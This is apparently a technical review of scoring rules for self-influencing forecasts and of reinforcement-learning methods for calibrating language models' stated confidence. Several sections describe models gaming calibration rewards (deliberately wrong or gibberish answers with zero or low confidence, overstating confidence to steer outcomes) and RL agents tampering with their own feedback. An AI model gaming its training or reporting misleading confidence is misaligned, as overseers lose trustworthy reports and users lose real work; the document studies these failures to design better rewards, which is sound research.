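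The versions disagree when the credence and the outcome merely share a cause. Suppose a hidden trait makes people both confident and successful, so that those with credence p succeed with frequency 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), but becoming more confident does not affect success. On the evidential version, the best credence under the Brier score is 0.767, as for the self-fulfilling forecast with the same response map. On the causal version, it is the probability the person already gives to success, since changing their credence would not change their chance of succeeding. On the deliberational version, it is the fixed point, 0.7, which is the only credence they would keep after learning that they held it.

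Greaves concluded from *Imps* that rational belief is not a matter of pursuing accuracy. Konek and Levinstein reply that she treats two evaluations as one. Adopting a credence is an act, which is good if it makes the world more as one wants it, whereas the credence itself is a state, which is good if it fits the world as it is. They use Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the detective should correct the notes rather than make the man swap the margarine for butter.

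On this account, Emily's best act is to adopt a credence of 0 in the visible child, but that would leave her in an irrational state, because she would know that credences of 1 in that child and in each of the others were more accurate than her own. In *Leap*, every credence looks best to the person who holds it. In *Promotion*, Alice would rather have a credence of 0.7 if hers is 0.3, and vice versa. One half is the only credence she would not want to change, though Konek and Levinstein deny that this straightforwardly makes it the recommended one.

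Konek and Levinstein accept that their theory recommends an act and a state that Emily cannot combine, and argue that only the recommendation about states concerns rational belief. That seems right about Emily, but the argument needs an extra principle. If she has credence 0 that the child she can see is there, she cannot use that credence to work out that it is mistaken, so they have her defer to the chances she knows. They concede that this principle is not fully general, since one could devise a case in which people gain accuracy by misjudging the chances themselves.

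Michael Caie, also in 2013, used a case with no fixed point to question whether credences should obey the laws of probability. The case is a sentence that is true if your credence in it is below 0.5 and false otherwise. If your credences in the sentence and its negation add up to 1, your total squared error is at least 0.5. If your credence is 0.5 in the sentence and 1 in its negation, the error is only 0.25. Konek and Levinstein say that their distinction between acts and states handles such cases too.

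Their defence of honest belief does not automatically cover stated confidence, because making a report is an act, and by their own account its effects count when a forecaster decides what to say. But a test similar to their evaluation of states can be applied to scoring. It holds the outcome probabilities at the values the report has produced and checks whether another number would have scored better. A report that passes this test is stable, and under a strictly proper rule it is a fixed point. The test rules out Emily's bargain, but it doesn't favour either 0.1 or 0.9 for the bank, or any one of Bob's credences over the others.

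### Calibrated forecasts of events that respond

A forecaster can be calibrated without any theory of how the world responds, so calibration may seem to avoid these disputes. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain how to achieve calibration by correcting past errors. In the simplest version, the forecaster says 1 if past forecasts have been too low in total and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0, this means repeating the previous outcome. After T rounds, the average forecast differs from the average outcome by at most 1/T, even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

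This forecaster does as badly as possible against the Covid policymakers. It forecasts 0 and an outbreak occurs, so it forecasts 1 next. The policymakers respond by preventing the next outbreak, so it goes back to forecasting 0. Every forecast is completely wrong, yet the average forecast and the average outcome both approach one half.

Matching overall averages is a weaker requirement than calibration. For calibration, Perdomo and Recht compute a weighted total of past errors for each possible next forecast, then choose a forecast whose total is zero, so that the next outcome can't compound the accumulated error. If no forecast makes the total zero, they choose 0 or 1, whichever prevents the error from compounding.

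Perdomo shows how to turn such a procedure into a forecaster for events that respond to forecasts. The procedure runs for n rounds on real responses and stores the forecasting rule it used in each. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the stored rules at random. For a fixed set of tests, the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, however discontinuous the response map is.

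This guarantee is compatible with the Covid example, where no accurate forecast exists, because the forecaster can randomize. Suppose the forecaster says 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The policymakers act only on 0.51, so an outbreak follows half of all forecasts, close to the average forecast of 0.505. Each individual forecast is still off by about one half. An outbreak follows every forecast of exactly 0.50, so those forecasts are miscalibrated when taken alone. But the algorithm that Perdomo uses to illustrate the result guarantees calibration only for tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and these treat 0.50 and 0.51 almost alike.

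For events with two outcomes, Perdomo also proves that a forecaster who passes a suitable set of calibration tests is stable, meaning that no rival in a chosen comparison class would have scored better on the outcomes that the forecaster produced. But the same forecaster can have the highest loss of all when each rival faces the outcomes that its own forecasts would produce. This happens with the response map f(p) = 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5). Its only fixed point is 0.5, so the calibrated forecaster always reports 0.5, explains none of the variation in outcomes, and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Every other report has a lower expected loss, and a report of 1 has a loss of 0.05.

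Perdomo counts this as a failure of calibration as a goal, which is fair if the aim is to make events predictable. But the report of 1 is less accurate than the report of 0.5. Its loss is lower only because it makes the event 95 per cent likely, and whether that is an improvement depends on the event.

Perdomo and Recht accept that calibration lets readers take "70 per cent" to mean 70 per cent, but say that beyond this it "doesn't mean much". The bank example shows that calibrated forecasts can lead to very different outcomes. If two newspapers each covered a thousand such banks, one always reporting a 10 per cent chance of a run and the other always reporting 90 per cent, both would be perfectly calibrated, but about 100 banks would suffer runs in the first case and about 900 in the second.

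## How the training method selects the report

Training with the same strictly proper rule can lead a forecaster to either the fixed point or the score-maximising report. The result depends on how the training procedure turns scores into updates, and in particular on whether a report gets credit for the outcomes it helped to cause. For the self-fulfilling event with f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), one common procedure leads to 0.70, which is accurate, and another leads to 0.767, which has the lowest expected loss.

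### Two slopes for one loss

Suppose a forecaster reports p, the event happens or doesn't, and a program then adjusts p to reduce the Brier loss (p − y)². The simplest adjustment treats the observed outcome y as a plain number and works out how the loss would have changed if p had been slightly different. That slope is 2(p − y). Over many repetitions y averages f(p), so the average slope is

2(p − f(p)).

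This is zero only if p = f(p), so on average the adjustments stop only at a fixed point. The calculation uses the value of f(p) but treats it as a constant, which programmers call a stop-gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the equivalent result for any smooth strictly proper rule. The average slope of the score is then g′(p)(f(p) − p), where g′(p) is the rate at which the forecaster's stake grows, so if g′ is positive, the updates again stop only at fixed points. A program applies the stop-gradient automatically whenever it differentiates the score of an outcome it has already observed.

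Differentiating the expected loss instead, including the effect of p on the outcome, gives the slope already used to find the best report:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The extra term is the credit for influence. In the example, it is −0.08 at a report of 0.70, so raising the report slightly would lower the expected loss. At 0.767, the two terms are +0.107 and −0.107, so they cancel.

f′ is usually unknown, so a program can't compute the extra term directly. A policy gradient still includes the term, because it scores each sampled report on the outcome that followed that report. For example, a forecaster might sometimes report 0.70 and sometimes 0.77. If its average loss is 0.2100 when it reports 0.70 and 0.2073 when it reports 0.77, the updates shift probability towards 0.77. If both reports were scored on the outcomes that follow 0.77, the 0.70 report would have the lower average loss,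 0.2044.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, which learns to estimate the score of each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate, has the same result. So do algorithms that explicitly estimate how the expected score changes with the report.

The difference between 0.2100 and 0.2073 is very small compared with the randomness of single outcomes. The gap would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 50,000 samples of each report. So although a policy gradient has its resting point at 0.767, a short training run could easily stop somewhere else.

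### Where the updates settle

The stop-gradient idea also covers a cruder procedure, in which the forecaster collects outcomes under its current report, replaces the report with the one that fits them best, and repeats. Under a strictly proper rule the best fit is f(p), so starting from 0.2 the reports are 0.6, 0.68, 0.696 and so on towards 0.70. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this repeated retraining for machine-learning models in general in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They proved that it converges to a unique stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model, and that it can diverge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. According to a later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a fixed factor each time, which is five in this example.

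By Banach's theorem, repeatedly refitting a probability forecast converges if the slope of f stays between −1 and 1 and is bounded away from both. Refitting can fail to converge if the slope is −1. Alice's chance of promotion was one minus her credence, so refitting from 0.3 gives 0.7, then 0.3, then 0.7, and so on. Small gradient steps avoid this cycle. If each step moves the report a tenth of the way towards the probability it produces, the reports after 0.3 are 0.34, 0.372, 0.398 and so on, converging to one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that small steps converge to a nearby fixed point under a condition that, for two outcomes, amounts to a slope between −1 and 1 at that point. With only two outcomes, any slope below 1 is enough, even a steeply negative one, because each step then moves the report towards the fixed point and a small enough step cannot overshoot it.

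When an event has several fixed points, the starting report affects where training ends. In the bank example, the slope is above 1 at 0.6 and below 1 at 0.1 and 0.9, so stop-gradient updates move away from 0.6 and settle at 0.1 or 0.9. Starting from 0.55, they go down to 0.1. A policy gradient that samples reports close to its current one would instead go up from 0.55 to 1. From 0.5, it would go down and stop at a local optimum near 0.03, where the chance of a run is about 8 per cent. A report described as "score-maximising" may therefore be only the best one that a policy gradient can reach from its starting report.

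When no fixed point exists, no single report is stable, but a random mixture of reports can be approximately stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) establishes results about such mixtures that hold however the data respond to the model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to find them with exponentially fewer deployments. For example, the Covid forecaster that alternates between 0.50 and 0.51 has an average loss of 0.255, and no constant report could have an average loss below 0.25 on the same outcomes.

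### Two meanings of regret

Learning theorists often judge an algorithm by its regret, the amount by which the best rival would have outscored it. Oesterheld and colleagues let the rivals see each report p and know f, but not the outcome. All are scored on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced, so the best rival reports f(p). Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected regret in a round is its squared error, (p − f(p))², so its average regret shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does. They prove this equivalence for any strictly proper rule, provided that the scores have bounded variance and everything varies continuously with the report. The reports don't have to converge, so a forecaster could switch between 0.1 and 0.9 for the bank indefinitely with zero regret.

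They contrast this with a definition by Jagadeesan and colleagues, which scores each rival on the outcomes that the rival's own report would have produced. Under it, only a forecaster that approaches the score-maximising report avoids regret. For the event with a slope of 0.2, always reporting 0.767 gives a regret of 0.0028 a round under the first definition and none under the second. Always reporting 0.70 gives none under the first and 0.0027 under the second. A guarantee of "no regret" is therefore little evidence of honesty unless one knows whose reports determine the outcomes used to score the rivals.

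### Direct losses on the confidence token

Language models don't output a number that a program can nudge up or down. They output tokens, the units of text that a model produces one at a time, and they choose each token from a probability distribution. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the direct method to that distribution. The model answers a question, a program records whether the answer is right (y = 1 or 0), and the method reads off the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each confidence from i = 0 to 100 per cent. The loss is the average Brier loss over the numbers the model might state:

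Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)².

Li and colleagues prove that this "tokenized Brier score" is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. After four minutes of training on 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions, the average ECE of Llama-3.1-8B over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11. For Qwen2.5-7B the drop was smaller, from 0.38 to 0.29.

Most recent work on stated confidence uses reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual method as combining the reward of Damani and colleagues with policy-gradient updates. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also rewards a low Brier loss, along with several other signals, but removing the Brier reward had little effect or even helped.

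With a recorded label, a policy gradient and direct training on the tokenized Brier score have the same average update. A policy gradient multiplies the loss of a sampled number i by the slope of log qᵢ. The model samples that number with probability qᵢ, and qᵢ times the slope of log qᵢ is the slope of qᵢ, so the average update over all the numbers is the slope of Σ qᵢ × (loss of number i). If y is the same whichever number the model states, this is the slope of the tokenized Brier score. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a closely related identity for a classifier that samples one of several options. They conclude that when the label is known, the direct loss reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling.

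The equivalence breaks down if the number can affect the label. A policy gradient then charges each number with the loss on the outcomes that followed that number. A direct loss would charge every number with the loss on the same recorded outcome, so it would lead to a fixed point even if the model stated its confidence first. This gives four cases:

| When the model states the number | Update | Where the number tends to settle |
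|---|---|---|
| After the answer | Direct loss | Probability that the answer is right |
| After the answer | Policy gradient | Probability that the answer is right |
| Before the answer | Direct loss | Fixed point |
| Before the answer | Policy gradient | Score-maximising report |

The reinforcement learning update to the confidence number itself therefore doesn't threaten the honesty of confidence stated after the answer. The same reward also reinforces the reasoning and the answer, unless developers assign credit for the confidence tokens separately. The risk is in the case in the last row. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents that state a confidence at each step of a task, with the task's final outcome as the label. An agent that states a low number early on may then act differently and so change the outcome.

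When Li and colleagues asked their trained Llama model to state its confidence before answering, its average ECE was 0.18, compared with 0.11 when it answered first. They attribute the difference to the information in the written answer. The test doesn't show whether the stated confidence changed any answers.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* points out that policy-gradient training learns only from confidence values that the model samples. If a model outputs 95 per cent in practically every rollout, training can't reveal that 77 would have scored better or that 70 would have been accurate.

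*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calibrates a model's confidence using the answers the model gives during reinforcement learning and whether each was right. Labels like these are set before training fits the confidence to them, so the confidence cannot influence them.

### Scoring against the average of several rollouts

Pre-answer confidence estimates how often the model would succeed, so a natural target for it is the average success of several attempts. This target removes most of the credit for influence. This argument is derived from the theory, not from an experiment.

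Suppose a model attempts a question N times, stating a fresh confidence before each attempt, and training scores each confidence against the share of the N attempts that succeed. A rollout that reports p succeeds with probability f(p), but it is only one of N, so raising f(p) by 10 points raises the expected share by only 10/N points. Let m be the average success rate of the other rollouts, which this report can't affect. The expected share is then m + (f(p) − m)/N. The expected loss is the squared gap between p and that figure, plus the variance of the share:

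[f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (N − 1)m(1 − m)]/N².

To find where training settles, set the slope with respect to p to zero while holding m fixed, then let all the rollouts report the same number, so that m = f(p). The result is

p − f(p) = f′(p)(f(p) − 1/2) / (N(N − f′(p))).

When N = 1, this is the usual condition for the score-maximising report. For the event with a slope of 0.2, the error is 5.3 percentage points when N = 1 and 0.06 percentage points when N = 8.

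The error shrinks partly because the average of eight attempts is less random than a single attempt, so the model has less uncertainty to remove. It also shrinks because each rollout gets credit only for its own loss, even though making the share more predictable also lowers the loss of the other seven. If the model stated one number before all eight attempts, the update would credit that number with its whole effect, and the error would be about 0.6 points.

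Comparing each rollout with its group's average reward reduces the remaining error. All eight reports are scored against the same share, so if they are close together, the one nearest that share gets the highest reward. Leaving a rollout's own result out of its target removes the incentive, and the report settles at the fixed point.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a closely related theorem about prediction markets in which many traders submit forecasts and the weighted average, which is the market's forecast, influences the event. In equilibrium, each trader's error is at most the usual limit multiplied by the trader's weight. For ten equal traders and a slope of 0.2, each error under the Brier score is about 0.4 points. The market's accuracy depends on every trader having a small weight. If one trader supplies most of the money, the small traders still forecast accurately, but the market's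 forecast may be quite inaccurate.

### Separating the number that acts from the number that training scores

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when agents can tamper with their own feedback. If an agent can press a button that raises its ratings, ordinary training rewards it for doing so. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, and the update uses only the rated action. Pressing the button still inflates the rating, but the rated action didn't cause the inflation, so it gets no systematic advantage from it. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learnt to tamper, while decoupled agents performed their tasks well without tampering.

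Oesterheld and colleagues relate decoupled approval to the stop-gradient and suggest it for scores that a program can't differentiate. Decoupled approval would also work for confidence that a model states before its answer. The model would draw two confidence values and write the first into its response. Training would score only the second against the correctness of the answer. On average, this update equals that of the direct loss, so it leads to a fixed point.

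This guarantee is weaker than the one Uesato and colleagues prove. They assume that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, in which case it doesn't change the average update. A stated confidence that changes whether the answer is right violates this assumption, because an extra correct answer helps a report of 90 per cent far more than a report of 10 per cent. Decoupling removes the reward for exerting influence, but the stated confidence still affects the labels. For example, if stating a low number makes the model give up, training will make its confidence match its accuracy when it gives up.

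### How the influence can return

Developers usually try several learning rates, save copies of the model during training and keep whichever version scores best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, show that such selection can bring back an incentive that the updates had left out. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and experience.

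In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers with an average of zero. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent predicted zero for both. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often predicted one number less accurately, which made the other predictable. Each learner was still updated by gradient descent, but the selection step compared losses that included the benefit of this predictability.

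The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round, so an agent that learns only from its immediate reward should never cooperate. Simple policy gradients passed this test too, and population-based training again often failed. Without any selection, Q-learning failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to be cooperating when it receives the reward for its earlier cooperation, so the algorithm wrongly credits that reward to the current action.

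Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment went to another. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to the baseline in both tests, except with small populations and frequent selection, where up to a fifth of actions were still cooperative. The method didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further.

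For confidence, a direct loss therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed point if developers then choose between models by their Brier loss. With a slope of 0.2, a model that states 0.767 beats the accurate one, which states 0.70, by so little that a benchmark of a few hundred questions would seldom detect the difference. With a slope of 0.6, a model that states 1 beats the accurate one by 0.09, and about 70 questions are enough to make that gap twice its standard error. Choosing by ECE would favour the accurate model in both cases, though a model that always states its overall accuracy could do equally well.

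The trained model may also pursue the score itself. A stop-gradient governs how training computes updates, but the resulting model may reason differently. This is clearest when the training data is historical, because the model's forecasts can't alter the past. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, suggest that such a model may learn to match its reports to its beliefs and never learn to steer outcomes, since steering doesn't improve the score in training. But a model that had learnt to give whatever report scores best would make the same forecasts on that data, and so receive the same updates. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a trained model may optimise something else when it makes new predictions.

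A game between two parts of a forecaster illustrates the difference. One part chooses the report and the other updates the belief. If each part responds to the other without looking ahead, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the reporting part moves first and anticipates how the belief will change, it chooses the score-maximising report. For the event with a slope of 0.2, the first way of reasoning gives a report of 0.70 and the second gives 0.767. Both give the same report on questions where the report has no influence, so only questions where it has some influence can show which way of reasoning a model has learnt.

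## Confidence stated before or after the answer: what the reward favours

When a model states its confidence after its answer, the stated confidence cannot change that answer, so a strictly proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating its confidence honestly. But training usually gives the whole response a single reward, so the confidence score also affects which answers the model learns to give. When the confidence comes first, a model can state low confidence and then make it accurate by answering badly. In either order, the behaviour that training favours depends on the size of the reward for a right answer relative to the penalty for miscalibration.

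### After the answer

Suppose the model's answer has a probability q of being right. The reward of Damani and colleagues is 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier loss. The 1 does not depend on the stated number, so the best number to state is q. The expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q².

The average reward rises with q, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 40 per cent chance earns 0.16. These two results make up the main theorem of Damani and colleagues, who call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards).

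Without the correctness reward, only −q(1 − q) would remain, which is highest when q is 0 or 1. A model often cannot be sure that an answer is right, but it can always make q 0 by giving an answer it is sure is wrong. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that already answered 63 per cent of their test questions correctly. It learnt to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. Its accuracy fell to zero, and so did its Brier loss and ECE, for which zero is the best possible score.

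The theorem fails if the log score replaces the Brier score. The expected reward of an honest model is then

q + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The expected reward is zero when q is zero, falls to −0.31 when q is about 0.27, and is positive only when q is above 0.65. A model whose best answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right would therefore earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

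Damani and colleagues also prove a general condition. At any stated confidence p, the loss after a right answer may exceed the loss after a wrong one by at most the correctness reward. Under the Brier score, the excess is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. Under the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

One test of this was a small guessing game in which the model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and must guess the next draw. When trained with the log score, the model named an option that did not exist, with zero confidence, on nearly every question. When trained with the Brier score, it guessed right 34.4 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the log-score model did not do this, and its accuracy was 59.5 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent for the Brier-score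 model.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1 per cent, while training on correctness alone gave an ECE of 0.37 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7 per cent, compared with 0.26 and 72.9 per cent. On six datasets unlike the HotpotQA training data, RLCR had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46, and was slightly more accurate.

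### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Later groups that retrained models with RLCR often found a larger loss of accuracy. *RL-ARC* reports that, with the same base model, RLCR scored 54.8 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.9 for correctness-only training. With a Llama model, the scores were 52.1 and 59.5. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8 per cent for RLCR and 40.0 for correctness-only training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

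Some of RLCR's apparent loss comes from the prompt. Ma and colleagues' correctness-trained model averaged 60.4 per cent over five benchmarks when it only had to answer, and 57.4 per cent when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR averaged 56.5 per cent, about one point lower than the correctness-trained model when both had to state their confidence.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between two updates. In an overconfident model, the calibration update lowers average confidence, which it can do by making high-confidence responses rarer. If those responses are also more often right, accuracy falls.

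Ma and colleagues' formula for the calibration update treats accuracy as a constant, as a stop-gradient does. But raising accuracy can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy by one point and average confidence by at most one point, so the gap cannot widen in an overconfident model. If the loss is the square of that gap, the accuracy and calibration updates therefore do not conflict in such a model. The conflict that Ma and colleagues prove depends on treating accuracy as a constant.

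The q² formula implies another way the RLCR reward can still favour lower accuracy. The theorem compares single answers, but training also selects methods of reasoning. Suppose one method is right 70 per cent of the time and gives the model no clue which answers are right. The model states 0.7 and earns 0.49 on average. Another method is right only 60 per cent of the time but always ends with a conclusive check, so the model states 1 or 0 and earns 0.60 on average. The reward favours the less accurate method because its results are easier to predict. The more accurate method would earn more only if the correctness reward were more than 2.1 times as large. No experiment has shown that this accounts for the measured losses.

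### Before the answer

Now suppose the model has stated a confidence p and has yet to answer. Under the Brier score alone, a right answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one −p². A right answer is therefore worth

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

more than a wrong one. This is the forecaster's stake in the event, as defined for forecasts that influence outcomes. After a report of 0.9, being right is worth 0.8 more than being wrong. After a report of 0.1, being wrong is worth 0.8 more than being right. The score rewards failure after any report below one half.

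With the Brier score, adding a reward of b for a right answer raises the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer to b + 2p − 1, where p is the stated confidence. This is never negative if b is at least 1. With the log score, the difference is b + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative whenever p is below 1/(1 + e^b). That threshold is 0.27 when b is 1 and 0.0067 when b is 5. No finite b brings it to zero, but a lower limit on the confidence the model may state would solve the problem.

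With b equal to 1, as in RLCR, the difference is 2p. After a report of zero, a right answer and a wrong one both earn exactly zero, so the model has no incentive to be right. If its accuracy is a, its expected reward is

2pa − p².

When p and a are both zero, a small change in either one alone leaves the expected reward at zero or lowers it. A model that has stopped attempting a question and reports zero confidence therefore has almost no incentive to try again, even though an honest attempt would earn a². The incentive is also weak when the reported confidence is low. At 5 per cent, a right answer earns only 0.1 more than a wrong one. Some training procedures counteract this by rescaling the rewards within each question. Slightly increasing the correctness reward b would also help, since at b = 1.2 a right answer always earns at least 0.2 more than a wrong one.

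Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, characterise every smooth reward that favours both honest confidence and the best possible answer. The rewards for right and wrong answers can each depend on the stated confidence in any way that meets two conditions. Together they must form a proper rule, and a right answer must never get a lower reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under a proper rule, the advantage of being right grows with confidence, so the second condition only needs to be checked near zero confidence. RLCR only just meets it, because at zero confidence it rewards right and wrong answers equally.

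Tan and colleagues derive their condition for a model that chooses its answer and confidence together. It matches the condition derived above for a model that has already stated its confidence, so one test on the reward covers both orders.

They also describe how a model could exploit a reward that fails the test. A model that can answer correctly 40 per cent of the time could state 20 per cent confidence and write gibberish on half its attempts, which would make its stated confidence perfectly accurate. Under the Brier score alone, its expected loss would fall from 0.24 to 0.16. A calibration plot would not reveal the change, because stating 40 per cent and answering normally would have been just as accurate.

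In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues found that training on the Brier or log score alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero on all four datasets. They also tried adding a reward for correct answers, but at half the size needed to offset the Brier penalty. In theory, the model can then expect a higher reward for deliberately answering wrongly when it has less than an even chance of being right.

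The effect of the smaller reward varied greatly between datasets. Compared with correctness-only training, accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing fell from 63 to 53 per cent on easy questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on hard ones. On one mathematics dataset accuracy fell to zero, but on another it hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on the second would have missed the problem.

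When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the log score to about a fifth of the weight of the correctness reward, a wrong answer earned more reward than a correct one only if the model's stated confidence was below about half a per cent. Accuracy then stayed close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

### When accuracy depends on the stated number

The calculations so far let the model choose how well to answer after stating its confidence. Suppose instead that its accuracy responds to the number in a fixed way, given by the response map f(p). The results below are derivations from the RLCR reward, not measurements. The expected reward is

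2p f(p) − p²,

and it is highest where

p − f(p) = p f′(p).

Under the Brier score alone, the right-hand side was (p − 1/2) f′(p). The correctness reward increases it because the model is now also rewarded for every extra right answer that its stated confidence brings about.

For the self-fulfilling example f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), the best report is about 0.933, which produces an accuracy of 0.747. The model overstates its accuracy by nearly 19 percentage points, compared with 5 under the Brier score alone. Its expected reward is 0.523, whereas the accurate report of 0.7 would give 0.49. Part of this gain comes from accuracy rising by almost 5 points, which developers want, but the stated confidence becomes much less informative.

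Adding the correctness reward can also change the direction of the error. On a harder question with the same slope and an accurate report of 0.3, the best report under the Brier score alone is 0.23, an understatement. With the correctness reward included, the best report is 0.40 and accuracy is 0.32. A positive slope then leads to overstatement on both easy and hard questions.

If high confidence makes the model answer less carefully, so that the slope is −0.2, the best report in the original example is 0.60 and accuracy is 0.72.

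A larger correctness reward makes the distortion worse. With b at 2 and a slope of 0.2, the reward is highest when the model reports a confidence of 1, which produces an accuracy of only 0.76. The reward that stops a model from answering wrongly to match a low stated confidence therefore also strengthens its incentive to overstate its confidence.

This result requires f to stay fixed, but f describes how the model behaves after stating each confidence, and training changes that behaviour. Suppose the model could reach an accuracy of 0.76 after any report, not only after stating certainty as before. For every p above zero, the reward is 2p higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, so the model does best to answer as well as it can. Its accuracy is then 0.76 whatever it states, so the slope of f is zero and the best report is the truthful 0.76. The expected reward for that report is 0.578,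 compared with 0.523 for exaggerating.

If a single reward scores both the answer and the stated confidence, and the model can pair any confidence with any accuracy within its ability, the best pair is always honest. This is because, for any given accuracy, expected Brier loss is lowest when the stated confidence equals that accuracy.

Training may not reach this point, because policy-gradient updates use only the responses the model samples. If the model states 93 per cent in nearly every response, it gets very little training in answering well after stating 76 per cent.

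In 2014, Masaaki Oka, Taiki Todo, Yuko Sakurai and Makoto Yokoo studied a similar problem in people who predict their own actions, such as when they will photograph a certain place for a crowdsourcing project. Under a strictly proper rule, a person's best declaration is self-fulfilling, because acting in their own interest afterwards makes it come true. A model that can answer well whatever confidence it has stated is in the same position.

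A model can state its confidence accurately and still behave badly, for example by stating zero confidence and then failing. In 2009 Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo studied how to prevent this. Their example was a company's internal prediction market on whether a product will be released, which might reward an employee for sabotage. They characterised the proper scoring rules that never reward actions against the interests of whoever pays for the forecast. If the payer wants the event to happen, an honest forecaster's expected score must never fall as the event becomes more likely. Damani and colleagues impose the same condition where the event is that the model's answer is right.

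### Two numbers with different targets

A model can state its confidence both before and after it answers. In CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, training compares the two numbers with different targets. The pre-answer target is the share of correct answers among all rollouts for the same question, and the post-answer target is whether that particular answer is correct. If three of eight rollouts succeed, the pre-answer target is 0.375 for all eight, while the post-answer target is 1 for the three that succeed and 0 for the other five.

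The reward applies to the whole response and is the sum of four equally weighted parts: 1 for a right answer, 1 for following the format, and 1 minus the squared error for each of the two numbers.

On held-out mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028, which was 52.5 per cent lower than the 0.059 of the best method with a single confidence. CALIBER's accuracy was 78.0 per cent, compared with 78.9 for correctness-only training. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022 and the best rival's was 0.023, but the rival's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones because it was nearly the same every time.

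These figures cover only the post-answer number, so they do not show whether the pre-answer number was accurate or affected the answers. Finlay and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report by its calibration on the same mathematics problems, so the results on other datasets are a cleaner test. The smaller model's ECE was 0.093 on graduate-level science questions, compared with 0.127 for the best single-confidence method, and 0.082 on trivia, compared with 0.121.

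Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. The smaller model's ECE on mathematics then improved slightly, from 0.028 to 0.024, but both models did worse on the other three datasets. The larger model's ECE on trivia was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones.

Finlay and colleagues trained in two stages because the pre-answer number is hard to train alongside the other rewards. All rollouts for a question share one target, so if they also state similar numbers, their pre-answer rewards barely differ. The update depends on differences between rollouts, and the correctness and post-answer rewards differ much more. When everything was trained together, the pre-answer numbers collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They therefore began by training only on the pre-answer number and the format, for the first 400 of 500 steps with the smaller model and the first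 100 with the larger one.

### Separate rewards for the number and the answer

Another approach, CoCA, rewards the confidence tokens and the answer tokens differently. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for a model that states its confidence first. The confidence tokens get minus the squared gap between the stated number and the success rate of the group. The answer tokens get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

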